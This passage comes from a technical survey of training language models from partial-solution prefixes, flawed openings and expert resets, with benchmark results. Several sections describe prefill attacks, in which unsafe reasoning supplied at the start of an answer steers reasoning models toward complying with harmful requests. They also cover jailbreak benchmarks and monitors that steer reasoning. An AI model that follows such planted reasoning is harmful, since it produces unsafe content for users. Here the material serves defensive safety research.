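Many language models learn to reason with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈)/8

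Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training shifts probability from the six wrong answers to the two correct ones. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The question then contributes nothing to the gradient, and the computing time used on it is wasted.

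Larger groups make a correct answer more likely, but it can still be rare. If the model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts contains a correct answer, compared with about one in 160 groups of 64. Starting some episodes closer to the goal solved the same problem in Kakade and Langford's chain of states. The equivalent for a language model is to supply a prefix of a correct solution.

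### An early test on summaries

In 2024, Chang and colleagues had already introduced *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization* (DR-PO), which starts each training episode at a random point in an existing text and lets the language model finish it. They developed it for a different purpose, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of texts, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, where the reward model is more reliable.

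Chang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, training this way produces a policy about as good as any policy the data cover. The data have to cover whole texts as well as single states, because people judge whole texts. A reward model trained only on poor summaries may score a good one incorrectly.

They tested DR-PO on a model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts, using human-written summaries for the resets. In comparisons on 600 posts, GPT-4 chose the model's summary over the human one 70.2% of the time after DR-PO, 62.3% after ordinary PPO, which always starts from the prompt, and 52.6% after direct preference optimization, which learns from preference comparisons without trial and error. In single runs with different shares of resets, the win rate was 60.7% with none, 66.5% with half and 68.5% when every episode began inside a human summary. In block stacking,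 resets had sometimes hurt because they left less practice with the first blocks. That may matter less here because the summaries were at most 53 tokens long.

The model trained with DR-PO also summarised news articles better than the one trained with PPO, although it had not been trained on news. GPT-4 still preferred its summaries to the human ones only 12.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for PPO. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, DR-PO beat both alternatives at three model sizes, from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

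A reward model gives graded scores, so one poor summary usually scores a little higher than another, and training can use the difference. A program that checks mathematics answers gives every wrong answer the same 0.

### Continuing a correct solution

Setlur and colleagues designed *PrefixRL* for questions that a model almost never answers correctly.

1. Let the starting model answer each question until one answer is correct, and save that solution.
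2. Cut the solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length.
3. Add each of the three prefixes to the question. With the original question, this gives four starting states.
4. From each starting state, let the model write eight continuations. Check the final answers and calculate the advantages within each group.
5. Update the model using only the tokens it has just written. The prefix stays out of the loss, so training does not directly make its tokens more or less likely.

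The last step avoids the problems of training on the saved solutions themselves, which the model is very unlikely to generate. When Setlur and colleagues trained the model to copy them before reinforcement learning, its answers became less varied, and after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning it solved fewer questions within 64 attempts. When they instead used the solutions during reinforcement learning, with weights to correct for their low probability, training became unstable.

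A prefix helps most if it contains the decisive idea. On five questions, Setlur and colleagues measured how accuracy changed as the prefix grew. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key step, then jumped.

### Why the best policy stays the same

PrefixRL trains on a different mixture of starting states from the one used for evaluation, so it could favour a different policy. Setlur and colleagues proved that it doesn't if the saved solutions are correct and the policy class contains a single policy that would write every one of them with certainty.

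Their experiments used 1,000 original questions and 3,000 prefixed questions made from them. If each correct answer earns one point, the highest possible total is 4,000. A policy that reproduces the saved solution to every question earns all 4,000 points, because it also continues every prefix correctly. Any other policy that is best on the mixture must therefore earn 4,000 too, which requires answering all 1,000 original questions correctly.

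A large network could probably memorize 1,000 solutions, so the second assumption is plausible here. If the class contained no perfect policy, improving on the prefixed questions could worsen performance on the original ones, or the reverse, as happened with the two kinds of cup when the robot couldn't tell them apart. A saved solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so its reasoning may still contain mistakes. The theorem describes the best policy, which training may never reach.

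For an idealized version of the method, which uses the natural policy gradient, Setlur and colleagues also bounded how far training falls short. Apart from constant factors,

gap ≤ √(K/T) + √(ln(T·F/δ)/N)

where T is the number of updates, N the number of continuations per update, F the number of candidate value functions and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. K measures how unlikely the saved solutions are under the starting model. If the model needed at most R attempts to find each solution, K grows only with the logarithm of R. Going from 1,000 attempts to a million makes the solutions a thousand times as expensive to collect, but it only doubles ln R, from 6.9 to 13.8.

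They also proved that ordinary training can need exponentially many attempts where PrefixRL does not. Their proof uses a task much like the imitator's tree of choices, in which only one sequence earns a reward.

### Compute and accuracy

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had failed each of the 1,000 training questions in all 512 attempts. Setlur and colleagues had first trained this model to write long chains of reasoning. They compared PrefixRL with ordinary reinforcement learning, with copying the saved solutions before reinforcement learning, and with two methods that train on the solutions during reinforcement learning. One of these two, LUFFY, groups a saved solution with seven new answers. All results below are for questions without a prefix.

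The strongest alternative was to train the model to copy the solutions before starting reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same accuracy on the training questions with about half the compute, even counting the compute used to find the solutions. At equal compute, its accuracy was 45 percentage points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Raising the group size in ordinary reinforcement learning from 8 to 64 brought only slow improvement. PrefixRL saved compute partly because the model wrote shorter continuations, with fewer than half as many tokens per batch.

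The improvement carried over to new questions. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, PrefixRL raised Llama's single-attempt accuracy from 38.2% to 61.3%, which was 12 points above the version that copied first. On another contest, HMMT 2025, it rose from 29.2% to 49.4%.

Gains were smaller in a separate test. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on hard questions with solutions written by another model, and used PrefixRL as a baseline. On new questions of the same difficulty, PrefixRL scored 36.2% and ordinary GRPO scored 30.1% with the same training compute.

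*POPE* (2026) describes a related method that gives the model a short prefix of a solution written by people or a stronger source, and instructs the model to build on it. Models trained this way solved 10% more of the hard training questions within 16 attempts. The gain persisted when the training set also contained easy questions, which otherwise tend to steer training toward what the model can already do.

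### Practice near the end improves the beginning

The theorem about the best policy applies only if training includes the original questions. Setlur and colleagues also trained models on prefixed questions alone, and these models still improved on the original questions. The researchers call this *back-generalization*.

The main experiment restricted training to prefixes within a certain range of lengths and then tested the model with prefixes of every length, including none. Accuracy rose first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter lengths, and eventually on the bare question. When all the training prefixes were very long, accuracy on the bare question took longer to improve, but the improvement was measurable after 800 steps.

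This could not happen if the policy were a lookup table. A table has a separate entry for every text, and the bare question is a different text from the question followed by 5,000 tokens of solution. Practice after the prefix would leave the entries for the opening of an answer unchanged. The model could improve only by finishing better when it happened to write the same prefix itself, an explanation known as *stitching*. Suppose it writes that prefix in 1% of attempts, finishes correctly from there 10% of the time, and never succeeds any other way. Learning to finish correctly every time would raise its accuracy only from 0.1% to 1%.

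A neural network uses the same parameters for every text, so training it to continue from a prefix can also change how it begins an answer. Setlur and colleagues tested this on two hard questions. For each, they trained only on prefixes of one saved solution and counted how often the model's answers mentioned a particular method.

On one of these questions, the prefixes steered the model toward a poor strategy. More than half of them mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about networks, and at first the model used it in almost 90% of its continuations. During training, this share fell steadily, while the share using Dirichlet's theorem rose from less than 2%. The model's answers to the question without a prefix changed in the same way, although it never trained on the question in that form.

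Because the loss leaves out the prefix, training doesn't reward the model for agreeing with it, and a method becomes more common only if continuations that use that method tend to succeed. Keyword counts on two questions are weak evidence about strategies in general, but they show that the model was not simply learning to repeat the prefix.

In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues replaced the prefix with a different question and its full solution. They trained the model on a question about the schedule of a sports league with 30 teams, preceded by a solved question about friendships among 300 people. Both can be solved by reasoning about how many links each member of a network has. The model then solved the league question within four attempts 63% of the time, compared with 18% after ordinary training on that question alone. It also solved the friendship question 60% of the time when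 asked it directly, although it had only seen that solution as context. When the two questions were unrelated, the extra context gave no such benefit.

The probability the model gave to the text of the friendship solution barely changed, so it had not memorized it. As an explanation, Setlur and colleagues speculate that a model may practise the opening of a problem even when it begins halfway through, because it often abandons an approach and starts again. If its internal state when it restarts resembles its state after reading the bare question, they suggest, a reward in one case changes its behaviour in the other.

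Back-generalization is weaker when the prefixes come from another model family. Llama improved little on the original questions when it trained only on long prefixes written by Qwen, even after 800 steps. With the usual mixture of prefixed and original questions, Qwen's prefixes worked about as well for Llama as its own, but Llama's prefixes were less useful for Qwen.

### Replaying a teacher's actions

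An agent's prefix is a series of actions, which the trainer can replay. In *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) replayed actions recorded from a stronger model, the teacher. They trained the learner, Qwen3-1.7B, in three text-based environments: TextCraft, where it crafts objects from recipes; BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a grid world; and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks. They cut each recording at up to three points, chosen where the learner's uncertainty about the next token changed most. In TextCraft, they kept a prefix only if replaying it led to the state in the recording.

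One version of the method leaves the prefix out of the loss, as PrefixRL does. The other, *Prefix-GRPO*, also trains the learner to take the teacher's actions in the prefix, more strongly when the average advantage of the continuation is further from zero. Each cell in the table gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training method | TextCraft | BabyAI | ALFWorld |
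|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.9% / 82.8% | 93.5% / 96.7% | 63.6% / 87.3% |
| Replay, prefix left out of the loss | 66.3% / 78.8% | 92.9% / 97.8% | 52.6% / 80.0% |
| Prefix-GRPO | 81.6% / 96.0% | 94.3% / 100% | 70.3% / 94.5% |
| Copying the teacher, then the best ordinary method | 88.1% / 96.0% | 94.9% / 97.8% | 76.5% / 93.5% |

Replay alone helped the learner little, and in ALFWorld it performed considerably worse than ordinary GRPO. The result was the opposite for mathematics questions, where leaving the prefix out of the loss worked well. This may be because the teacher's recordings came from a different model, a case in which Setlur and colleagues also saw weaker transfer, but the agent experiments don't isolate the cause.

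Ordinary reinforcement learning after copying the teacher was the most reliable method. Its average success rate was more than six points above Prefix-GRPO's in two environments and slightly higher in the third. Wang and colleagues emphasize that Prefix-GRPO solved the most tasks at least once in eight attempts. But the test sets contained only 90 to 200 tasks, so its lead over the method in the last row is at most two tasks in any environment. Most of the results also come from single runs.

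### How much of the answer to supply

PrefixRL chooses its prefixes once, before training. As the model improves, it completes more of them correctly in all eight attempts, and it learns nothing from those attempts. Halfway through a training run with fixed prefixes, Beliaev found that the model was answering most questions correctly every time, while still failing every attempt at a set of harder ones.

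A success rate near 50% avoids both extremes. Zhu and colleagues count the pairs that consist of one correct and one wrong answer. A group of eight answers with k correct has k(8 − k) such pairs, which is 16 if four are correct and 7 if one is. The success rate also affects how many groups are usable, because a usable group needs both correct and wrong answers. At a success rate of 50%, 99% of groups have both, compared with 57% at a success rate of 10% and 8% at a success rate of 1%.

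Beliaev built a controller that keeps the model's success rate near one half. Every ten updates, it lengthens the prefixes if the model succeeds too rarely and shortens them if it succeeds too often. Harder questions get somewhat longer prefixes than easier ones. In the last fifth of training, the maximum prefix length shrinks to zero so the model practises writing complete answers.

On the new hard questions, the controller raised accuracy to 48.2%, compared with 36.2% for PrefixRL and 30.1% for ordinary GRPO. The compute budget did not include the initial measurements of difficulty, which only the controller needed. Its advantage over ordinary GRPO shrank from 22 points with a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 9 points with a 4-billion-parameter one. Differences between targets from 37.5% to 62.5% were within the margin of error, but a target of 12.5% gave a clearly worse result, 41.9%.

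These experiments also support back-generalization. Without the forced withdrawal of prefixes at the end, accuracy on bare questions still reached 44.8%, although the controller had already shortened many prefixes as the model improved. After full training, the model answered about 17% of the questions it had originally failed in all 16 attempts. Beliaev does not report this figure for ordinary GRPO, which would also have solved some of them. Beliaev also points out that a model that succeeds half the time on the last part of a solution may be learning something easier than one that succeeds half the time on the whole.

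A different target makes sense if the model also learns from the prefix. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, analyse a method that keeps a continuation if it is correct and otherwise uses the complete reference solution. They take the model's own correct answers as the ideal training material and measure how far the resulting texts are from it:

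distance = ln(p/q) − d·S + (1 − d)·ln(1 − d)

Here p is the model's chance of answering the question correctly without a prefix, and q is its chance of writing exactly the reference solution. S is the negative logarithm of the model's probability of writing the rest of the reference after the prefix, so it is larger when that text is less likely. The symbol d is the chance that the model finishes correctly in its own way. The last term is always between −0.37 and 0, so the best prefix is roughly the one with the largest d·S.

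If a short prefix gives d = 0.1 and S = 80, a medium one d = 0.5 and S = 40, and a long one d = 0.95 and S = 5, the products are 8, 20 and 4.75. The medium prefix is best. The long one nearly always leads to a correct answer, but it leaves the model little to write. One method learns which prefix lengths work best on average. With it, Qwen3-4B solved 67.3% of questions from five mathematics benchmarks within twelve attempts, and Qwen3-8B solved 70.0%. These were the highest rates among the methods tested, but another method had slightly higher average accuracy per attempt.

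Zhu and colleagues raise the success rate on questions the model usually fails and lower it on questions it usually solves, using only the model's own attempts. If one or two of eight attempts succeed, the model gets the opening of a successful attempt to continue from, and if six or seven succeed, it gets the opening of a failed one. The method discards groups in which all eight attempts fail, so it can't help with questions the model never solves.

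They tested it on coding agents, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With Qwen3-14B, training reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and the best score rose from 27.4% to 29.5%. With Qwen3-32B, training came within normal variation of the ordinary method's best score in 173 hours instead of 268.

Another experiment on mathematics questions compared the two kinds of prefix. Ordinary training took 211 steps to reach its best training score. Head starts alone reduced this to 186 steps, and adding handicaps, which make the model continue from its own failed attempts, reduced it to 110. Most of the speed-up therefore depended on the handicaps.

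## Does training from flawed reasoning teach models to recover?

Prefixes of correct solutions let a model practise finishing sound reasoning, but not abandoning flawed reasoning. Clean prompts may not give it much of that practice either, because a model that usually opens its answers well rarely reaches the states that follow a bad opening, so those states contribute little to the gradient. If a misleading prompt later leads the model into one of them, it may continue the flawed reasoning.

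### Models tend to follow a bad opening

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first posted in October 2025, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the opening of the reasoning affects the answers of *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and measured the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe. They then made each model continue from the first 200 words of reasoning written by the smallest model, which was also the least safe. The average percentage of safe answers from the other four fell from 58.4% to 37.1%. The largest model, which had been the safest, fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

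Openings taken from the safest model's reasoning raised the other four models' average safety score from 43.9 to 63.8. Peng and colleagues report that the models' relative gains averaged 91.7%, but much of that comes from the smallest model, which rose from 14.0 to 51.1. Without it, the average gain is 34%. Qwen3-4B, which normally scored 95.2, did worse with openings from either DeepSeek model, probably because both were less safe than Qwen3-4B. In mathematics, openings from the smallest model similarly cut the largest model's accuracy from 89.8% to 82.8%.

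A model may follow a bad opening in its reasoning even if it can recognize one. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that most models could tell whether a passage of reasoning addressed the question. Accuracy dropped sharply when a model's own reasoning began with the same unhelpful passage. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to continue from a short, irrelevant opening.

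### Rewarding a change of course

Peng and colleagues developed a method called *RECAP*, which makes bad openings part of reinforcement learning. The type of prompt determines the opening.

- Harmful requests get reasoning that leans toward complying. A DeepSeek model with weak safeguards wrote five candidates for each request, and the researchers kept one that a safety classifier rated unsafe, or the least safe of the five if none qualified.
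- Harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), get reasoning that leans toward refusing. A version of the same model, fine-tuned on refusals, wrote these openings.
- Mathematics questions get no opening.

Half of the harmful and alarming-sounding prompts get a 500-word opening, and the rest start without one. The model writes 16 continuations from each start. As in PrefixRL, training changes the probabilities only of the tokens after the opening. The reward depends only on the final answer: a classifier's safety score for harmful requests, a helpfulness score for harmless ones, and a check against the known answer in mathematics. A continuation that goes along with the opening gets a low reward, so the advantage favours continuations that depart from it.

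The openings probably also make easy prompts useful for training again. If a model answers 99% of harmful requests safely, about 85% of its 16-answer groups contain only safe answers, and it learns nothing from those groups. Unsafe openings lead to some failures again. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* used failed openings for the same purpose on questions that the model usually solved.

### Gains over ordinary training

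The training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics questions. Peng and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models, built on Llama-8B and Qwen-14B. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same prompts without openings. Both this training and RECAP used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each cell below gives the Llama model's score, then the Qwen model's. Scores after training are averages over three runs.

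| Test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, direct harmful requests | 57.8 / 68.7 | 96.8 / 99.0 | 99.7 / 99.0 |
| Safety, same requests with an unsafe opening | 45.1 / 49.2 | 79.2 / 80.5 | 98.7 / 98.1 |
| Safety, disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 / 34.4 | 72.9 / 77.6 | 88.8 / 91.7 |
| Safety, disguised requests (Fortress) | 60.8 / 57.9 | 68.9 / 67.9 | 86.8 / 80.2 |
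| Helpfulness, harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 / 96.0 | 78.0 / 96.8 | 91.9 / 96.8 |
| Accuracy, mathematics (MATH500) | 81.0 / 86.4 | 82.2 / 88.8 | 83.6 / 90.0 |

Ordinary training was already nearly enough for direct requests. The large gain with an unsafe opening is less surprising than it looks, because RECAP trains models on such openings, although a different model wrote the ones used in the test. The disguised requests are better evidence, since RECAP scored 12 to 18 points higher than DAPO on them without any opening. RECAP also avoided the loss of helpfulness that DAPO caused in the Llama model but not in the Qwen model.

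On disguised requests, the RECAP-trained model reconsidered its reasoning partway through in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% after DAPO. When the researchers did supply an unsafe opening, 69% of first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's continuation, so the model was not just reacting to the switch from the supplied text to its own. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's entire reasoning with unsafe text and let it write only the answer. RECAP still scored 98.1 with Llama and 96.5 with Qwen, compared with 70.3 and 73.5 for DAPO. Some of the protection therefore comes from how the model writes its final answer, not only from recovery during its reasoning.

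Automated judges produced most of these scores. On a sample of 250 answers, human judges agreed with them closely and rated 92.8% of RECAP's answers safe, compared with 82.0% for DAPO. All the tests use fixed prompts or scripted attacks, and attackers who keep adapting to a particular model may succeed more often.

### How much flawed reasoning to supply

In separate runs with the Llama model, Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests that came with an opening. These runs used only the 2,000 harmful and harmless requests, and the harmless ones had no openings. As the share rose from 25% to 100%, safety first improved and then declined, but it always stayed above DAPO's level. At 100%, the model never practised starting its own reasoning on a harmful request. Larger shares also led to more needless refusals, and 50% gave the best balance. An even mixture of starts had also worked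 best when FILTER trained simulated walkers.

Length mattered in a similar way. Between 100 and 500 words, longer openings generally made the model safer without making it less helpful. At 700 words, the safety and helpfulness scores both fell.

Training with safe openings did worse than training with no openings. The model could earn its reward by continuing the opening, so it learned little about correcting flawed reasoning. Good openings helped in PrefixRL because the model almost never solved those questions without them.

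### Starting from the model's own unsafe reasoning

RECAP uses openings written by other models and keeps them fixed throughout training. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such openings cover only a small part of what can go wrong and differ from the learner's own reasoning, which changes as it learns. Their method instead collects starting states from the learner's current mistakes.

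1. A guard model reads each attempt and judges, at every token, whether the reasoning so far is unsafe.
2. If it flags two tokens in a row, the program cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores the result with its prompt. The store holds 256 entries, and new ones push out the oldest.
3. New attempts start from stored entries whenever there are any, and otherwise from clean prompts. Attempts that began from the store can't add to it.
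4. The reward is 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful, safe answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

This is a restart memory like those used in robotics and board games, with a safety classifier choosing the states. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 3,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. To test recovery, they made the models continue from unsafe reasoning that the models themselves had produced. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

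| Model | Unsafe reasoning supplied | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | First 50 tokens | 31.3 | 38.9 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | All of it | 11.5 | 14.5 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | First 50 tokens | 52.8 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | All of it | 22.0 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | First 50 tokens | 56.6 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | All of it | 40.6 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

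Self-ReSET also did best on disguised requests without an opening. On WildJailbreak, it scored between 91.3 and 95.1 with the three models, while RECAP scored between 74.9 and 93.0. Helpfulness and mathematics scores stayed close to those of the original models. Recovery was much rarer when the unsafe reasoning looked harmless. On a test in which each reasoning step played down the request's danger, Self-ReSET gave safe answers 23.5% of the time with the Qwen-7B model and 37% with Llama, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP.

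The comparison with RECAP needs care because Zhang and colleagues used their own version of the method. RECAP's code was not yet public, so they rebuilt it from the description, with their own prompts and reward. Their version did slightly worse than DAPO on WildJailbreak with Qwen3-8B, which they take as a sign that fixed openings help stronger models less. But Peng and colleagues report that RECAP raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's score on the same benchmark from 80.7 to 90.7.

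Self-ReSET also depends on its guard, because unsafe reasoning that the guard misses never becomes a starting state. In a check on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, 94.2% of the guard's warnings were right, but it missed 904 unsafe pieces, about a third of the total.

### Wrong turns in mathematics and household tasks

In mathematics, a program can check whether a model has recovered. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, collected wrong solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained larger models to reach the right answer from the beginnings of those solutions. The wrong beginning stays out of the loss. Its length, as a share of the wrong solution, adapts separately for each problem:

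new share = old share + 0.2 · (success rate − 0.75)

If the model recovers in all 16 attempts, the next opening includes another 5% of the wrong solution. If it recovers in only 8, the next opening includes 5% less. The share of the wrong solution included starts at zero and can't exceed half.

On clean questions from five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B trained from flawed beginnings averaged 42.2% accuracy, compared with 39.6% for ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-8B averaged 44.9%, compared with 43.0%. Training from correct beginnings by the same small model lowered accuracy to 36.6% for Qwen3-4B and 39.6% for Qwen3-8B, much as safe openings had done in the RECAP experiments.

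These gains are modest, and flawed reasoning may not account for all of them. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained with openings made of random tokens, it reached 40.5%, which is about a third of the improvement over GRPO. DenoiseRL also made the model's answers 1.89 times as long during training, so some of the benefit may come from longer reasoning.

The source of the errors also mattered. Training on openings from the learner's own mistakes reached 40.7%, less than training on the small model's mistakes. The apparent conflict with Self-ReSET may come from how the mistakes were collected. Self-ReSET keeps replacing old mistakes with new ones, while DenoiseRL took the learner's mistakes from a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning. Those openings were the most harmful at first, but late in training they lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the small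 model's.

Recovery training brought larger gains in ALFWorld, the household environment where replaying a teacher's correct actions had not helped. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent from states reached by the small model's actions. Its success rate was 96.3% in familiar settings, compared with 80.7% under ordinary GRPO, and 88.1% in new settings, compared with 79.9%.

*PivotOPD* (2026) measures recovery in ALFWorld directly. It replayed 72 decisive mistakes eight times for each agent and let the agent continue from there. The untrained agent recovered in 48 of 576 attempts (8%), and an agent trained by standard distillation, which learns from a teacher model, recovered in 117 (20%). Adding training on how to avoid such mistakes also made the agent better at recovering from them, raising the total to 264 (46%). The full method, which also teaches recovery, reached 419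 (73%).

### Copying written corrections

Supervised training can also include mistakes. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model rewrite 1,000 pieces of reasoning so that each contained a mistake and its correction. In 800 of them, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful request and then stops doing so. In the other 200, it starts to refuse a harmless request and then switches to helping. The learner is trained to copy the whole text, including the mistake, whereas RECAP leaves the flawed part out of the loss.

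The table shows results for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. The attack supplies 150 pieces of reasoning that start out safe and then turn toward compliance.

| Training data | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 16.8% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples without mistakes | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| RealSafe-R1, 15,000 examples | 14.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvChain, 1,000 examples | 9.3% | 18.0% |

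AdvChain resisted the attack best and refused few harmless requests. Training on a larger share of corrected temptations made attacks less successful, and training on a larger share of corrected hesitations reduced needless refusals. But a strong model also wrote the test attacks, in much the same form as the training examples, so the test may favour AdvChain.

### Noticing an error without help

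A study of simpler tasks gives reason to doubt that models trained to imitate corrections learn to correct their own mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, then trained three small models to announce each error and correct it. In Sudoku, one model then recognized 94% of the inserted errors, but only 8% of the errors made by a copy of it trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, another model recognized 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of those made by its copy.

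The artificial errors were fairly realistic. In multiplication, the program that inserted them could reproduce at least 95% of natural errors exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context in a way that inserted ones don't, which may be why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts works better. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might transfer the skill more easily.

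Models are also worse at correcting an error when it appears in their own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of a user's errors would correct about 28% of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap, so the models were often able to correct their own errors but did not do so unprompted. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction removed 76.0% of the gap.

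Natural errors were again harder to catch. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known the right answer in the remaining cases.

An outside monitor can detect problems for the model. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes a system that monitors the reasoning and inserts a short safety reminder when it detects a problem. It reduced the share of successful attacks on one model from 63.3% to 5.7% without any training.

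Tests with supplied openings are also hard to interpret, because a model that changes course may be correcting an error or declining to continue words it does not recognize as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted statements into models' answers that contradicted their usual preferences on harmless questions. When asked, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned unaltered text. It also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion as foreign. In a test where the supplied text described serious misconduct, it disowned 88% of the transcripts.

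## Do expert-derived starts leave dangerous blind spots?

RECAP and Self-ReSET deliberately put language models into bad situations so that the models could practise recovering. A trainer who takes every starting state from a careful expert leaves such situations out. A good driver slows down before a sharp bend, so recordings of that driver never show a car entering the bend too fast. A policy whose training always starts from those recordings may not recover if it does enter too fast, and a test that starts from the same recordings probably won't reveal the problem. A set of states where a policy fails despite doing well in training and tests is called a *blind spot*.

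### Four links in the argument

The worry rests on a chain of four claims.

1. A careful expert avoids dangerous states, so ρ_E gives them little or no probability.
2. A learner that starts from ρ_E therefore rarely practises in them.
3. After deployment, a mistake or an outside disturbance takes the policy into one of them.
4. The policy fails there.

The first claim is true of dangers that an expert can avoid, such as entering a bend too fast. It is less true of dangers that arise even when the expert drives carefully, such as a child running into the road, because a large enough set of recordings will contain some of these moments.

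The second claim leaves out what happens after a reset. The trainer chooses only the first state, and the learner then makes its own mistakes. In the Lava Bridge maze, the expert never touched the lava, but the learner often died when it started from expert states near the lava. The learner gets less practice with hazards that are farther from the expert's path. Suppose it reaches a hazard only by taking three wrong actions in a row. If it takes a wrong action 30% of the time, it reaches the hazard in 2.7% of such attempts. At a 1% error rate, it does so in only one in a million, so practice there almost stops as the policy improves. If entering the hazard ends the episode, the learner can learn to avoid it but not to recover from it.

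The trainer can also mix in ordinary starts, as FILTER does. This brings back the early mistakes that expert resets skip, but outside disturbances appear only as often as the task produces them.

Whether the third claim matters depends on how often the hazard occurs and how much harm it does. A policy that fails every time in a situation that arises in one of 10,000 episodes loses only 0.01 percentage points of its success rate. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, warn that, for this reason, training to maximize average reward may disregard rare but critical situations.

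Theory can't settle the fourth claim. If a gust of wind sometimes leads even the best policy to a state that μ leaves out, the mismatch coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. But a neural network may still handle a skid it was never trained on, because it was trained on similar ones, and experiments are needed to measure how far it generalizes in this way.

### One hazard in 10,000 episodes

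Suppose a car meets an icy patch in one of every 10,000 drives. A million training episodes from ordinary starts would then include about 100 icy patches. If the trainer instead starts 1% of the episodes on ice, the learner meets it about 10,000 times and gives up only 1% of its other practice.

Extra practice with a hazard can do harm if the policy can't recognise it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) give the example of icy roads in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Ice is hard to spot in advance, so a car that trains on too much of it may drive slowly even in fair weather.

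Jiang and colleagues show that changing how often situations appear in training is harmless when the policy can tell from its observations so far which situation it is in, and when training includes every situation that can occur in use. A car with a reliable ice sensor meets the first condition, but if its training never includes ice, it fails the second and has a blind spot.

An unreliable sensor leaves the policy in between. Suppose the wheels slip on 90% of icy roads and 0.1% of dry ones. At the true frequency of icy roads, the chance that a slip was caused by ice is 8%. In the training mixture it is 90%, so the policy learns to react to every slip as if ice were very likely.

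Jiang and colleagues propose a correction, *SAMPLR*. The trainer still picks icy roads often, but at each step the program calculates how likely each possible state is, given what the car has observed so far and the true frequency of ice. It then draws a state from those probabilities and trains on the reward and next state that would follow. Before the car has observed any sign of ice, the updates use the true one-in-10,000 chance of ice. Once the car is clearly skidding, the chance they use is close to 100%, and the car gets plenty of practice at skidding. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under SAMPLR is also optimal at the true frequencies, for every history that training covers. In two test domains, SAMPLR learned robust policies where robust prioritized level replay failed. The method requires a simulator that can return to a chosen state. It also requires the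 true frequency of the hazard, which may be hard to estimate when the hazard is rare.

### Ring-shaped groups in Go

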